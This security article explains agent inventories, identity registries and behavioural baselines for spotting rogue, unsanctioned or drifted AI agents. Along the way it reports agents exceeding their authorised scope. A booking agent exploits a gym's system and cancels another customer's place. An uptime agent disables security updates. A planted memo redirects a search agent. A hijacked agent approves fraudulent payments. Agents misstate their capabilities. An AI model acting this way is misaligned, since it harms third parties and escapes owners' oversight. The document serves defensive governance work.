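# Agent inventories and behavioural baselines for detecting rogue and unsanctioned AI agents

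## Rogue, unsanctioned and drifted agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Organisations now run many agents with access to mail, files and business records, often without a person approving each step. An agent inventory is a maintained list of an organisation's agents that records the owner, purpose, version, permissions and lifecycle state of each. A behavioural baseline describes how an agent is expected to behave, and a security team compares the agent's later behaviour with it. Teams use both to notice agents that should not be running or are doing something they should not.

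Both records depend on terms that people in the field use loosely. "Rogue agent" has at least two published meanings, and journalists use it even more loosely.

### What an agent is, and the trace it leaves

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its cyber security counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It describes an agent as a language model combined with outside tools, data sources, memory and a planning workflow. A person sets the goal and the conditions that start the agent, which then works without continuous human intervention.

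In a constructed example, a company's finance department runs an invoice agent. The agent can read the accounts-payable records, which show what the company owes its suppliers, and the mailbox that receives supplier invoices, but it is not allowed to pay anyone. Each evening it checks the day's invoices against the records and reports any that do not match. The accounts-payable manager owns the agent and reads the report.

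The model receives its instructions and a list of tools. It produces a request to use one of them, the surrounding software executes the request and passes back the result, and the model uses that result to pick its next step. Each such action is a tool call, with a tool name, arguments and a returned result. The trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls and their results in one session. Part of one evening's trace might look like this:

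| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search mail | Received today, with attachment | 14 messages |
| 2 | Read message | Message 1 | Invoice from a paper supplier for £1,840 |
| 3 | Read record | Open orders with that supplier | One order, for £1,480 |
| 4 | Search mail | Supplier's name, last 60 days | A message announcing a price rise |
| 5 | Write report | "Amount differs from order; see price notice" | Saved |

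Nobody programmed step 4. The model chose it because the two amounts differed, and in another run it might have gone straight to the report.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that operators also log the user's prompts, the agent's use of its memory, its internal reasoning, and any change in its identity or privileges. They admit that such logs grow very large and that much of the content is repetitive or loosely structured. If a tool does part of its work outside the monitored system, the trace contains the call and the answer but not everything that happened in between.

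An ordinary program could do much of the invoice agent's job under a service account, which is a login that belongs to software rather than a person. The program would be easier to monitor because a programmer has written its steps in advance, whereas an agent's steps are determined during the run. The agencies note that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because the model's output is partly random and the agent's context and surroundings change. Some agents start sub-agents for parts of a task, and operators do not always see these chains of delegation. An agent may also use the credentials of the person it serves, in which case the access log can show that person's name. Proofpoint, a security vendor, says that if an attacker subverts such an agent, the agent keeps the credentials and "still passes every permission check".

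Conventional software can also act outside its intended limits. *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a deployment error left one server running dormant code from 2003. Every trade was valid and authorised. The fault lay in a particular piece of code on a particular machine, whereas an agent's fault may lie in a sentence that the model read in a document.

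### Three separate properties

Sanctioned behaviour is what the accountable owner has authorised an agent to do, and with which tools, data and limits. It is usually narrower than what the agent's permissions allow. The invoice agent's mailbox login may permit sending mail as well as reading it, though the manager never asked it to send any. If the agent writes to a supplier about a missing invoice, it passes every access check but still goes beyond its sanctioned behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes almost the same case, in which a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors sends one of them a request for a quote. It attributes such violations to a mix of excess permissions, ambiguous instructions and intermediate steps that no person approved.

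An *unsanctioned* agent runs without the approval of the organisation whose systems it uses, however it behaves. A *rogue* agent acts outside its sanctioned behaviour, whether or not the agent itself was approved. The cause may be misalignment (it pursues something other than what its owner meant), error or compromise by an attacker. A *drifted* agent has undergone a lasting change in behaviour from its baseline, whether or not the change does harm.

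An agent can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose the company moves the invoice agent to a newer model, and the agent now reads whole email threads instead of single messages. Its tool calls double, and its reports stay as good as before. The agent has drifted, but it is neither rogue nor unsanctioned. If it instead emails a supplier once and never does so again, it has briefly gone rogue without drifting.

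Snyk's lesson describes a fictional agent, Indexer, that is both drifted and rogue. Indexer reads documents from approved repositories and updates a company's search index, and it works correctly for months. Then it processes a planted page, written like an internal memo, that recommends broader coverage and treats reader engagement as the best sign of a document's value. Nothing on the page looks like a command, but Indexer applies this new interpretation of its task to all its later work. It follows links out of the approved repositories, which its permissions had always allowed, and scores security advisories as irrelevant because few people open them. Other agents come to rely on the result. Investigators eventually look into it and find no exploit, malicious code or policy breach.

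The table below sets presence on the inventory against conduct, with constructed examples.

| | Inside sanctioned behaviour | Outside sanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed** | The invoice agent matches invoices and writes its report. | The invoice agent emails a supplier and promises a payment date. |
| **Unlisted** | An employee connects a personal assistant agent to the work mailbox to summarise messages, and it does only that. | The same assistant follows an instruction hidden in a message and forwards customer records to an outside address. |

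In the lower row, "inside" can only mean inside what the employee asked the assistant to do, because the company never authorised it to do anything. An unlisted agent is also not always unsanctioned. A manager may have approved it and forgotten to file the entry, so its absence from the list is a reason to ask about it.

An outsider may be unable to tell which column an agent belongs in. In February 2026 a GitHub account named "MJ Rathbun" offered a bug fix to matplotlib, a popular Python project, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer there, rejected it. Gizmodo reported that a post attacking him then appeared on a blog under the same name. The operator later came forward. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the agent was an instance of OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents, and had its own accounts and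 used models from several providers. Whether it was rogue depends on what the operator had authorised, which Shambaugh had no way to know when the post went up.

A security team finds the agents in the lower row by comparing the inventory with the agents it observes running. The Five Eyes agencies recommend repeating this check periodically. The comparison uses only identity, so on any day of Indexer's decline it would have shown a known agent with the right permissions.

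The team has to compare traces with a baseline to find the agents in the right-hand column, and it normally has neither for an unlisted agent. Even if it had the employee's traces, it would see an assistant summarising mail, which is harmless even though nobody approved the agent. Snyk similarly distinguishes proving that an agent is Indexer from proving that Indexer still works within its declared scope.

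Comparing traces with a baseline can also fail. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool in the workflow of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges, then changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. An inventory would not help, and a baseline might not be much better, because the agent normally manages approvals and the fraudulent ones would differ only in their details. The invoice agent is easier to monitor. Its owner has ruled out all payments, so a single payment call shows that something is wrong.

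### Two published meanings of "rogue agent"

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) published a list of the ten most critical security risks of agentic applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The tenth entry, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents". Three project leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describe it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and cite an incident with an agent from the software company Replit.

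According to two vendors, Snyk and PointGuard AI (*OWASP ASI10*), ASI10 concerns what an agent does once its behaviour has begun to diverge. An attack that causes the divergence falls under other entries, such as goal hijack (ASI01) or supply chain tampering (ASI04). Commentators differ on which agents qualify. Snyk refers to malicious or compromised agents, while TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and the security firm Aikido refer to compromised or misaligned ones. Zealynx, also a vendor, argues that the entry requires no malice and would include a customer-support agent that closes tickets after partial answers because its operator scores it on closed tickets. The wider reading seems better, given that Sotiropoulos and colleagues put misalignment first in their own description.

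Aikido summarises OWASP's mitigations for ASI10 as strict governance, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), behavioural monitoring and kill switches. Monitoring is on the list because a rogue agent's individual actions may all appear legitimate, as SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* explains. Snyk adds a manifest, a machine-readable file that declares the inputs, tool patterns and outputs the owner expects. Software can then block an action outside the declared scope even where permissions allow it. Snyk concedes that such manifests are an emerging practice and that most teams have never written one.

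The Five Eyes agencies use "rogue agent" more narrowly, for a single compromised agent in a multi-agent system that spreads false information to the other agents or exploits their trust until failures cascade. The routes to compromise they list are attacks, including credential theft, identity spoofing and supply chain tampering. They cover misalignment separately, under "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". Their example is an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. They call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets its goal as written but in a way that defeats the goal's purpose.

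The uptime agent is therefore rogue on the wider reading of ASI10 but not in the agencies' sense. A definition based only on conduct, meaning any action outside sanctioned behaviour, covers both the uptime agent and the compromised agent. It suits detection because, when an alert fires, a security team can see what the agent did but usually cannot yet see why. However, it groups hijacked agents with merely overzealous ones, which need different responses. After a hijack, the team has to revoke credentials and look for other affected agents. If the agent found a loophole, the owner has to rewrite the task or close the loophole.

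### The gym-booking assistant

An Australian case tests these definitions. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, used an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. According to the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page, it happened on 30 April 2026 and the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ABC News reported it on 10 August.

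The agent found that it could book classes far beyond the gym's normal limit. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether there was a way to move up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, tested this by cancelling the place of the person who was first on the waitlist, and reported that Bird was now third. Bird asked it to put the other customer back, but it could not, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. The public account comes largely from Bird and the messages he shared, so the database lists the exploit as "reportedly" having happened.

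If the account is right, the agent was rogue, because Bird, its owner, had approved the tool and the goal but not the removal of a stranger from the list. Nothing suggests that an attacker was involved. The advance bookings are harder to classify because reports differ. Axios says the agent used the flaw to make them, while Tom's Hardware says it offered Bird the option. If Bird accepted such an offer, he approved bookings that broke the gym's rules, which is misuse by a person rather than rogue behaviour by an agent.

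Whether the agent was also unsanctioned depends on whose approval counts. It was an approved tool on Bird's side, but it was also using the gym's booking system, and as far as public accounts show, the gym had not approved any agent. The incident was not drift, because a single act is not a lasting change.

Published labels for this incident differ, just as the definitions do. Tom's Hardware put "rogue" in its headline. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes Bird as saying that the bot "was not malicious. It was helpful." In a statement on 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the incident under goal misalignment and specification gaming, in line with its guidance. The incident would probably fall under ASI10 as Zealynx reads it, although it lacked the concealment that Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention, since the agent told its user what it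 had done.

An inventory on Bird's side would have listed one approved agent and raised no concern. A baseline for a booking assistant would have been more likely to detect the problem. A booking assistant reads timetables and changes its own user's bookings, so a call to cancel another member's reservation stands out. But a check that ran only after the call would have been too late for the person at the top of the waitlist.

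## What an agent inventory records, from registration to retirement

Before a company can list its agents, it has to decide what counts as one. Suppose the company with the invoice agent extends it to offices in Leeds, Cork and Lyon. Each office has a live copy and a test copy, all using the same language model. Leeds and Cork share one set of instructions, and Lyon has a French version. Every evening, each live copy runs one session, in which it starts a short-lived sub-agent for each of its office's 14 new invoices.

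| Unit | Meaning | Invoice agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that chooses the actions | 1 |
| Configuration | A model with a particular set of instructions, tools and settings | 2 |
| Deployment | A configuration installed in one place, with its own owner and access | 6 |
| Running instance | One session of a deployment | 3 each evening |
| Sub-agent | A helper that an instance starts for part of its task | 42 each evening |

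The company could truthfully report any of these totals, and over a 30-day month the sub-agents alone would come to 1,260. An organisation's agent count therefore means little without a stated unit.

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) also registers six agents for one human-resources job, one for each combination of three models and two hosting methods. When a newer model comes out, the scheme adds a new record linked to the old one, so upgrading all six agents would bring the total to twelve records until the old versions are retired.

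For a security team, the deployment is probably the best unit to record, because each deployment has its own owner and credentials and can be switched off without affecting the others. If the Leeds office's copy of an agent starts emailing suppliers, an entry for the configuration it shares with other offices would not show which office to call. An entry for each running instance would be out of date within a day. The inventory can hold one entry per deployment, with its version history, while logs record instances and sub-agents and refer back to that entry.

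### Hard cases for the count

An agent with a new prompt remains the same deployment, so its entry keeps its identifier and gets a new version number. The inventory still has to record the change, because one added sentence, such as "chase any missing invoices", could make the agent write to suppliers.

Some proposals tie an agent's identity to its contents instead. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, would give each agent a short-lived identity bound to facts that other systems can verify, such as a signature over its current code and model. Services would check that identity whenever the agent performs a critical operation, and an agent with altered code would fail the check. But prompts are often stored separately from the code and model, and editing such a prompt would leave the signature valid. An organisation that adopts this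 kind of scheme should therefore sign the prompt as well.

Standards bodies have not settled how to identify sub-agents. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from a US government cybersecurity centre, leaves open whether the details attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. The invoice readers run for perhaps a minute each, so permanent entries for them would clutter the inventory. A workable compromise is to list the parent and the kinds of sub-agent it may start, and to give each sub-agent a temporary credential that names the parent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that agents not start unapproved delegation without an explicit expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

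A coding assistant that runs under an employee's login is harder to inventory. If 200 developers install one, the company has one product and 200 deployments, but its access system may record all the agents' activity as the developers' own. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this problem. An agent that takes over a user's rights on a local machine can act as that user across many systems, and is hard to track as a separate actor in a central identity register. NIST expects people to keep using local agents and suggests confining the agents to hardened environments or strict sandboxes.

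A single inventory entry for the product, with a list of the employees who have it, would show the company where the assistant is installed but not who took a given action. The company needs a separate credential for each installation to distinguish the assistant's actions from the developer's.

### The fields of a record

The table below has an example record for the live invoice agent in Leeds. The details are invented, and the last column shows how investigators would use each field.

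| Field | Invoice agent, Leeds | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and keys | invoice-leeds-live; fingerprint of its current public key | Match a logged request to this deployment and cut off this one alone |
| Owner | Accounts-payable manager; deputy in finance systems | Ask whether an action was authorised, and reach someone who can stop the agent |
| Purpose | Match the day's invoices to orders and report differences; no payments | Judge whether an action that the system permitted was also sanctioned |
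| Model and prompt version | Exact model release; prompt 7, dated 3 March | Check whether a change in behaviour coincides with a new model or prompt |
| Tools | Search mail, read message, read record, write report | Recognise a call to a tool that the agent should not have |
| Data | Supplier mailbox, accounts-payable records | Work out what may have leaked |
| Permissions | Mailbox: read and send. Records: read | Estimate the worst that the agent could have done |
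| Parent agent | None; may start invoice readers | Follow an action back to whatever started it |
| Lifecycle state | Published on 10 March; review due 10 September | Tell whether the agent should have been running |
| Baseline version | Baseline 4, built with prompt 7 | Compare the trace with the right description of normal behaviour |

The inventory lists the agent's purpose next to its permissions, so it is easy to see that the agent doesn't need the right to send mail. Someone probably gave it the standard mailbox role because that was quicker than defining a narrower one. If the company removes the right to send, the agent can't email a supplier even if its instructions or an attacker tell it to.

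The model field needs to specify the exact release. Kang and Wang's sample record identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their table of agents lists the same agent under "Sonnet 4". If that agent's behaviour changed, an investigator would first have to find out which model it had been running. The sample record also has no field for keys, permissions or an owner, although Kang and Wang include the owner among the details to record at registration. It contains evaluation scores, the date of the last evaluation, and links to the previous and next versions. Their schema suits a team deciding whether an agent is good enough to use, but a team responding to an incident would also need the agent's keys, permissions and owner.

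An investigator also needs the record as it stood on the day of the incident. If someone overwrites "prompt 7" with "prompt 8", nobody can later tell which prompt the agent was using when it misbehaved.

An owner might list the model, prompt and tools with the agent's other components in an agent bill of materials. Software teams already keep a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, so that when one turns out to be vulnerable they can look up which programs contain it. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that newer versions of the idea add models, datasets and configurations. For the invoice agent, the list would include the mail connector and the library that reads PDF attachments. If the library's maker announced a compromise, the company could search its inventory for every affected agent in minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its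 partners refer buyers of agent systems to the existing US list of minimum elements for a software bill of materials, and also recommend a trusted registry of third-party components.

### Separate keys and denial by default

Under the same guidance, the inventory also serves as a registry that other systems check before granting an agent access. Developers should build each agent as a distinct principal, an actor that the access system recognises individually, with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a trusted registry that ties each identity to its authorised roles, and periodically reconcile it with the agents actually running. It should deny access to any agent or key not in the registry.

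In the Leeds office, a request to read an order could go like this:

1. The agent's software opens a connection to the records system and presents a certificate that contains its public key.
2. The records system checks the certificate, and checks that the caller holds the matching private key.
3. A central policy service looks the key up in the registry and finds the agent's state and roles.
4. If the key is missing, the agent has retired, or its role does not include reading orders, the policy service refuses the request and logs the refusal.

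The agencies want this check on every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on the cached access decisions. An attacker then compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent can still call sensitive account functions because no system rechecks its permissions.

Agents that share a key look identical in a log. If all six invoice deployments used the same key, the company could not tell which one had made a request, and revoking the key would stop all six. The agencies add that attackers can steal keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly.

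Denying access to unregistered agents by default gives people a practical reason to register them. If a developer forgets, the agent cannot open the records system, and the developer usually finds out on the first run. Refused requests also reveal some unregistered agents, though finding the rest takes other methods. The drawback is that errors in the registry cause outages. For example, if an administrator deletes the wrong entry, the Leeds office gets no report that evening.

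The check fails completely when an agent uses a person's credentials, because the policy service receives only a developer's valid login and cannot detect the assistant using it. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* finds that organisations typically treat agents as human users, shared service accounts or simple background programs. A registry cannot identify agents as such under any of these arrangements.

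The check also can't catch agents that never request access through the system. An employee can export a customer list and give it to an agent on a personal account. The logs would show the export as an ordinary download, and the agent would then use the list outside the company's systems. The gym had a similar problem with Andrew Bird's booking assistant, since it had no registry of agents to consult.

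An attacker may also hold a key or token that passes the check. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen commercial signing key to forge access tokens, the digital passes a system issues after a login. They took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA completed the guidance in September 2026. It covers key protection, token lifetimes, revocation and logging, for automated services as well as people. It applies to any registry of agents, because the registry can only be as reliable as the keys it lists.

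The Five Eyes agencies would also require agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code. That would catch an attacker who had replaced the invoice agent's program, but it would not have caught Indexer, the search agent in Snyk's lesson, because a planted document changed how Indexer interpreted its task without changing its code.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked whether an agent's identity should outlive a task, which details are essential to that identity, whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. In an August post, NIST said that agents need their own unique identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Under this approach, an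 agent acting for a developer would have a separate identity with a recorded link to the developer, instead of using the developer's password.

NIST followed with ten design principles on 27 October 2026. More than 600 responses to the concept paper helped to shape them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent has an accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so the inventory's permissions field has to come from the owner and the policy service, never from the agent's own account of what it needs.

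NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a detailed practice guide. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments it received and is still taking more on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.) An organisation that sets up an inventory now is working ahead of the standard, so it would be wise to keep its record format easy to change.

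None of these documents requires a company to keep an agent inventory. The Five Eyes guidance makes recommendations, and NIST's principles are a starting blueprint. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a later set of US government practices on agent incidents, which are also voluntary. They are for developers training and evaluating frontier models, so they would not apply to the finance department in Leeds. For most companies, the reason to keep an inventory is therefore its usefulness.

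### Catalogues that help agents find each other

Many products with "registry" in their name are catalogues that help a developer, or another agent, find an agent or tool for a particular job. A governance inventory instead records which agents an organisation has and what each is allowed to access. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registry designs, most of which are meant for finding agents or tools.

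An A2A agent card, the simplest of the five, is a file used in the Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents. It is typically under a kilobyte, and the agent's operator publishes it at a standard web address. It lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The operator writes the card and can change it at any time. A card is good evidence that an agent exists, or that someone says it does, but it does not show that the organisation whose systems the agent uses has approved the agent.

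The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools, and its registry is a central catalogue of the servers that provide those tools. Publishers must log in through GitHub, and must prove control of a domain to publish under its name. These checks give some assurance about who published a mail connector, for example, but they do not show which agents in a company use it or whether anyone allowed them to.

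Only one of the five, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, resembles a governance inventory. Agents that employees create in two Microsoft products appear automatically in the company's identity directory, where administrators manage their access and lifecycle alongside those of people. Nobody has to remember to register these agents, but agents built with other products are not added automatically. Singh and colleagues could say little about how well Entra Agent ID works, because the technical documentation was not yet available. Their teams are also building two of the other designs, AGNTCY's directory and the NANDA index, and they favour decentralised designs like these two. That is a reason for some caution about their ranking, though their descriptions are still useful.

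A discovery catalogue can carry some governance information. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes cards that list each agent's certificate details, lifecycle status and registration expiry date. Its search service leaves out revoked agents and those whose entries have expired. Such a catalogue would help a company choose between outside agents, but it would not record what the company had authorised each agent to do on its systems.

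A governance inventory could borrow two features from AgentHub, the design by Pautsch and colleagues. Each version of an agent has a manifest that lists its capabilities, permissions, dependencies and connections. When someone publishes a version, the registry puts the manifest into a standard form and computes its hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes. The registry stores the manifest under that hash and never edits it. Anyone who retrieves the file can recompute the hash to check that it hasn't changed. For example, if the invoice agent's manifest listed four tools on the day of an incident and someone later added a fifth, the hash would no longer match.

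AgentHub also logs every lifecycle change with a time and a reason, and never overwrites earlier entries, so an investigator could see when and why an agent went from active to deprecated. However, a matching hash proves only that the manifest is unchanged. It would still match if the publisher had claimed capabilities the agent lacks or left the prompt out of the file.

Pautsch and colleagues have so far tested only the search function, with tests of revocation and lifecycle changes still to come. They used eight agents and 24 queries, and each query had one intended best match. A combination of keyword and meaning-based search ranked the intended agent first for 83% of queries and took about half a second. When they added a stage that interviewed the candidate agents, the figure fell to 74% and a search took 101 seconds. The team noticed agents misrepresenting their capabilities during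 this test, which is a reason not to fill an inventory from agents' self-descriptions.

### From draft to retired

The lifecycle field matters most when other systems act on it. Kang and Wang propose five states. A draft agent is on record but nobody has evaluated it. An approved agent has passed a first evaluation and can go into trials. A published agent serves real users and appears in searches by other agents. A deprecated agent is being phased out, and a retired one no longer runs, although its evaluation history remains. The registry allows an agent to change state only if the required evidence is present.

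| Change of state | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Draft to approved | The agent reaches every minimum score in its first evaluation |
| Approved to published | It keeps reaching them over several rounds, and a person signs off |
| Published to deprecated | Its scores fall too low, a newer version passes, or its last evaluation is too old |
| Deprecated to published | It passes every test again and gets fresh approval |
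| Published to draft | It fails critically, for example through harmful output or a data breach |
| Deprecated to retired | A grace period has ended, its users have moved to a replacement, and it has no traffic |

The minimum scores include 0.90 each for correct answers and accurate tool use, and 0.70 for helpfulness. The agent may give harmful output in at most 5% of cases. An agent whose evaluation is overdue gets an automatic re-test and loses its published state only if it fails.

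Kang and Wang tried this on Amazon's AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, using their six HR agents, whose tools ran on invented data. Each agent answered five prompts in the first evaluation. The four agents that used Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models moved to "published" status. The two that used Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at "approved" because Nova Pro scored only 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations. It had scored above the minimum on single questions, so a team that tested only those would have passed it.

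Kang and Wang's trial left much of the lifecycle untested. No published agent got worse during the trial, so they worked through a hypothetical demotion. They backdated timestamps to test the check for overdue evaluations. They describe the work as a validation of the architecture and don't claim statistical significance. The results also show the managed Nova Pro agent as passing the first evaluation, although it scored 0.80 for correctness and their own rules set a minimum of 0.90.

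Five prompts are far too few to test a 5% limit on harm. An agent that gives a harmful answer one time in five would give none in a five-prompt test about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 prompts in a row without a harmful answer. Kang and Wang put the cost of four evaluation rounds a month at $2.10 per agent. At the same price per prompt, four rounds of 59 prompts would cost about $25 a month per agent.

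The scores also mostly measure how well an agent answers, and none compares its permissions with its purpose. The invoice agent could pass every test and be published while still having permission to send mail from the supplier mailbox. The first approval should therefore include a review of the record, in which the owner and someone from security go through the tools, data and permissions and ask what each is for.

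### Changes that reopen approval

Kang and Wang send every new model version back to draft, which seems right, since the new model may behave differently with the same instructions. They give prompt-only changes as an example of low-risk updates that might one day get a fast track. But the content of an edit is a better guide to risk than whether it changes the prompt or the model. A new heading for the evening report is harmless, while the sentence about chasing missing invoices, also a prompt-only change, would alter the invoice agent's behaviour more than many model upgrades would.

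A new tool or a wider permission should always require a new approval. Two scenarios in the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin with a missing review. In one, an organisation evaluates a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. In the other, a customer-support agent gets a third-party scheduling component without a thorough check of its privileges. A new data source should also require a new approval, because it can bring in confidential material or documents that contain planted instructions.

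A change of owner should also reopen approval because, even if the agent behaves as before, the new owner has not yet authorised what it does. A short review is enough if the new owner reads the agent's purpose and permissions and agrees to them.

An agent's model can change without anyone at the company touching the agent. If the company refers to a hosted model by a general name, the provider may put a newer release behind that name, which makes the inventory record wrong. Where the provider allows it, the owner can specify the exact release in the agent's settings, so that each upgrade is deliberate and gets a new version number. Whether a change of model also calls for a new behavioural baseline is a separate decision.

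### Revoking keys and replacing owners

In Kang and Wang's retirement procedure, the grace period ends, traffic stops, the registry marks the agent as retired and the operator shuts down its runtime. The procedure does not mention keys, which is a serious gap because a credential can keep working after the program that used it has shut down. If the invoice agent's mailbox key still works after the agent is retired, anyone who finds a copy in an old settings file can read suppliers' mail under the name of an agent that no one is watching any more.

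A safer order for the invoice agent would be:

1. Stop the evening schedule and wait for the last session and its sub-agents to finish.
2. Revoke the agent's certificate, and cancel any access tokens that it or its sub-agents still hold.
3. Remove its rights in the mailbox and the records system, and delete any keys that outside services issued to it.
4. Mark the entry as retired, with the date and reason, and keep the record and traces for later investigations.
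5. Watch for refused requests that use the old key.

The second step is easy to get wrong, because a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting it until it expires, even if the company has revoked the certificate. Short lifetimes limit the damage. In the NANDA index, as Singh and colleagues describe it, credentials often last less than five minutes, and other systems can check a list of revoked ones. The Five Eyes agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete. A refused request in the fifth step may come from a forgotten test copy or from someone who has stolen the key.

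Retirement depends on someone deciding that an agent should be retired. Kang and Wang give some protection against what they call orphaned versions, old releases that stay published after being replaced, by automatically deprecating the old version when a new one is published. Their check for overdue evaluations would not find an agent without an owner, because the re-test is automatic and a pass renews the evaluation date. If the accounts-payable manager who owns the invoice agent leaves, the agent could keep its access to the mailbox, continue passing its tests and write a report every evening that nobody reads.

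The company can prevent this by linking the owner field to its staff directory. When an owner's employment ends, the deputy takes over for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and has to find a new owner or retire the agent. If neither happens, the policy service suspends the agent's key. An expiry date on the registration, like the one on Zhang and colleagues' cards, covers owners who are still employed but have lost interest, provided that a person has to renew the registration. In both cases, suspension is better than immediate retirement because another department may depend on the report. If that department complains, the company will know who the next owner should be.

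## Finding agents that are not on the inventory

An inventory contains only the agents that someone registered. Comparing it with the agents observed running reveals running agents that are missing from the inventory, as well as listed agents that were not observed.

Suppose the company with the six invoice deployments lists no other agents. Over one week it observes seven agents, including every listed one except the Lyon test copy. The two unlisted agents are a personal assistant that a salesperson connected to the work mailbox and an old copy of the Leeds agent that survived an upgrade. Comparing only the totals, six and seven, would suggest that the list is missing one agent, when it is missing two and one listed agent was not observed.

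| Mismatch | Possible explanation | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, not listed | Nobody approved the agent | Find out who started it and what it can reach |
| | A manager approved it but never filed the entry | Ask the manager, then file it |
| | The list has it under another name | Compare keys and owners |
| | The company replaced it, but it still runs | Revoke its key |
| | It is not an agent | Look at what the program does |
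| Listed, not seen | It runs rarely, perhaps only at year end | Check its schedule |
| | Nobody uses it any more | Retire it |
| | It has broken down | Tell the owner |
| | It runs where the company collects no evidence | Extend the monitoring |
| | It works under a person's login | Give it its own credential |

An agent in the lower half of the table may still have a working key, and if it is in fact running unobserved, nobody is checking its behaviour. Teams can easily neglect these agents because they appear inactive and so seem harmless.

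Reconciliation depends on recognising the same agent in different records. An agent may appear as "Invoice helper" on its hosting platform, as an application number in the identity system, and as a process name in the server's security software. Without a shared identifier, such as the fingerprint of the agent's key, these records can look like three separate agents.

In *What is an AI agent registry?*, Identra, which sells agent discovery, recommends recording discovery and approval separately. It also recommends comparing the permissions listed in each entry with those the agent holds. Separating discovery from approval matters more now that some products register every agent they find. CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, sells an identity service that registers each agent as soon as CrowdStrike's monitoring software discovers it (CrowdStrike, 2026). The service decides on access separately,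 so registration alone doesn't give an agent access. But if a customer treated that registry as its list of approved agents, the set of agents seen but not listed would always be empty, even if some agents had never been approved.

### Four sources of evidence

**Agent platforms.** When an employee builds an agent in a service such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the service keeps a record of it, and an administrator can usually export the list. Astrix, a security vendor, collects such records from Microsoft Copilot, Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex, OpenAI and Salesforce Agentforce, according to Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents*. The records are detailed, but they leave out agents built elsewhere, such as a script that calls a model in a loop. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked IT and security professionals where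 unexpected agents had turned up, the most common answer, at 51%, was internal automation or scripting environments.

Platform listings also contain drafts, abandoned experiments and chatbots that only answer questions. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) counts only agents that are in production and had at least one user engagement or autonomous run in the past 28 days. This filter excludes abandoned drafts but would also exclude an agent that runs once a quarter.

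**Credentials and OAuth grants.** An agent that reads a mailbox has to log in, and it may use a service account, an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests) or an OAuth grant. OAuth is a standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. When the salesperson connects the assistant to the work mailbox, the mail system records the application's name, who granted access and what the grant covers. That record exists even if the assistant runs on a private phone or in another company's cloud.

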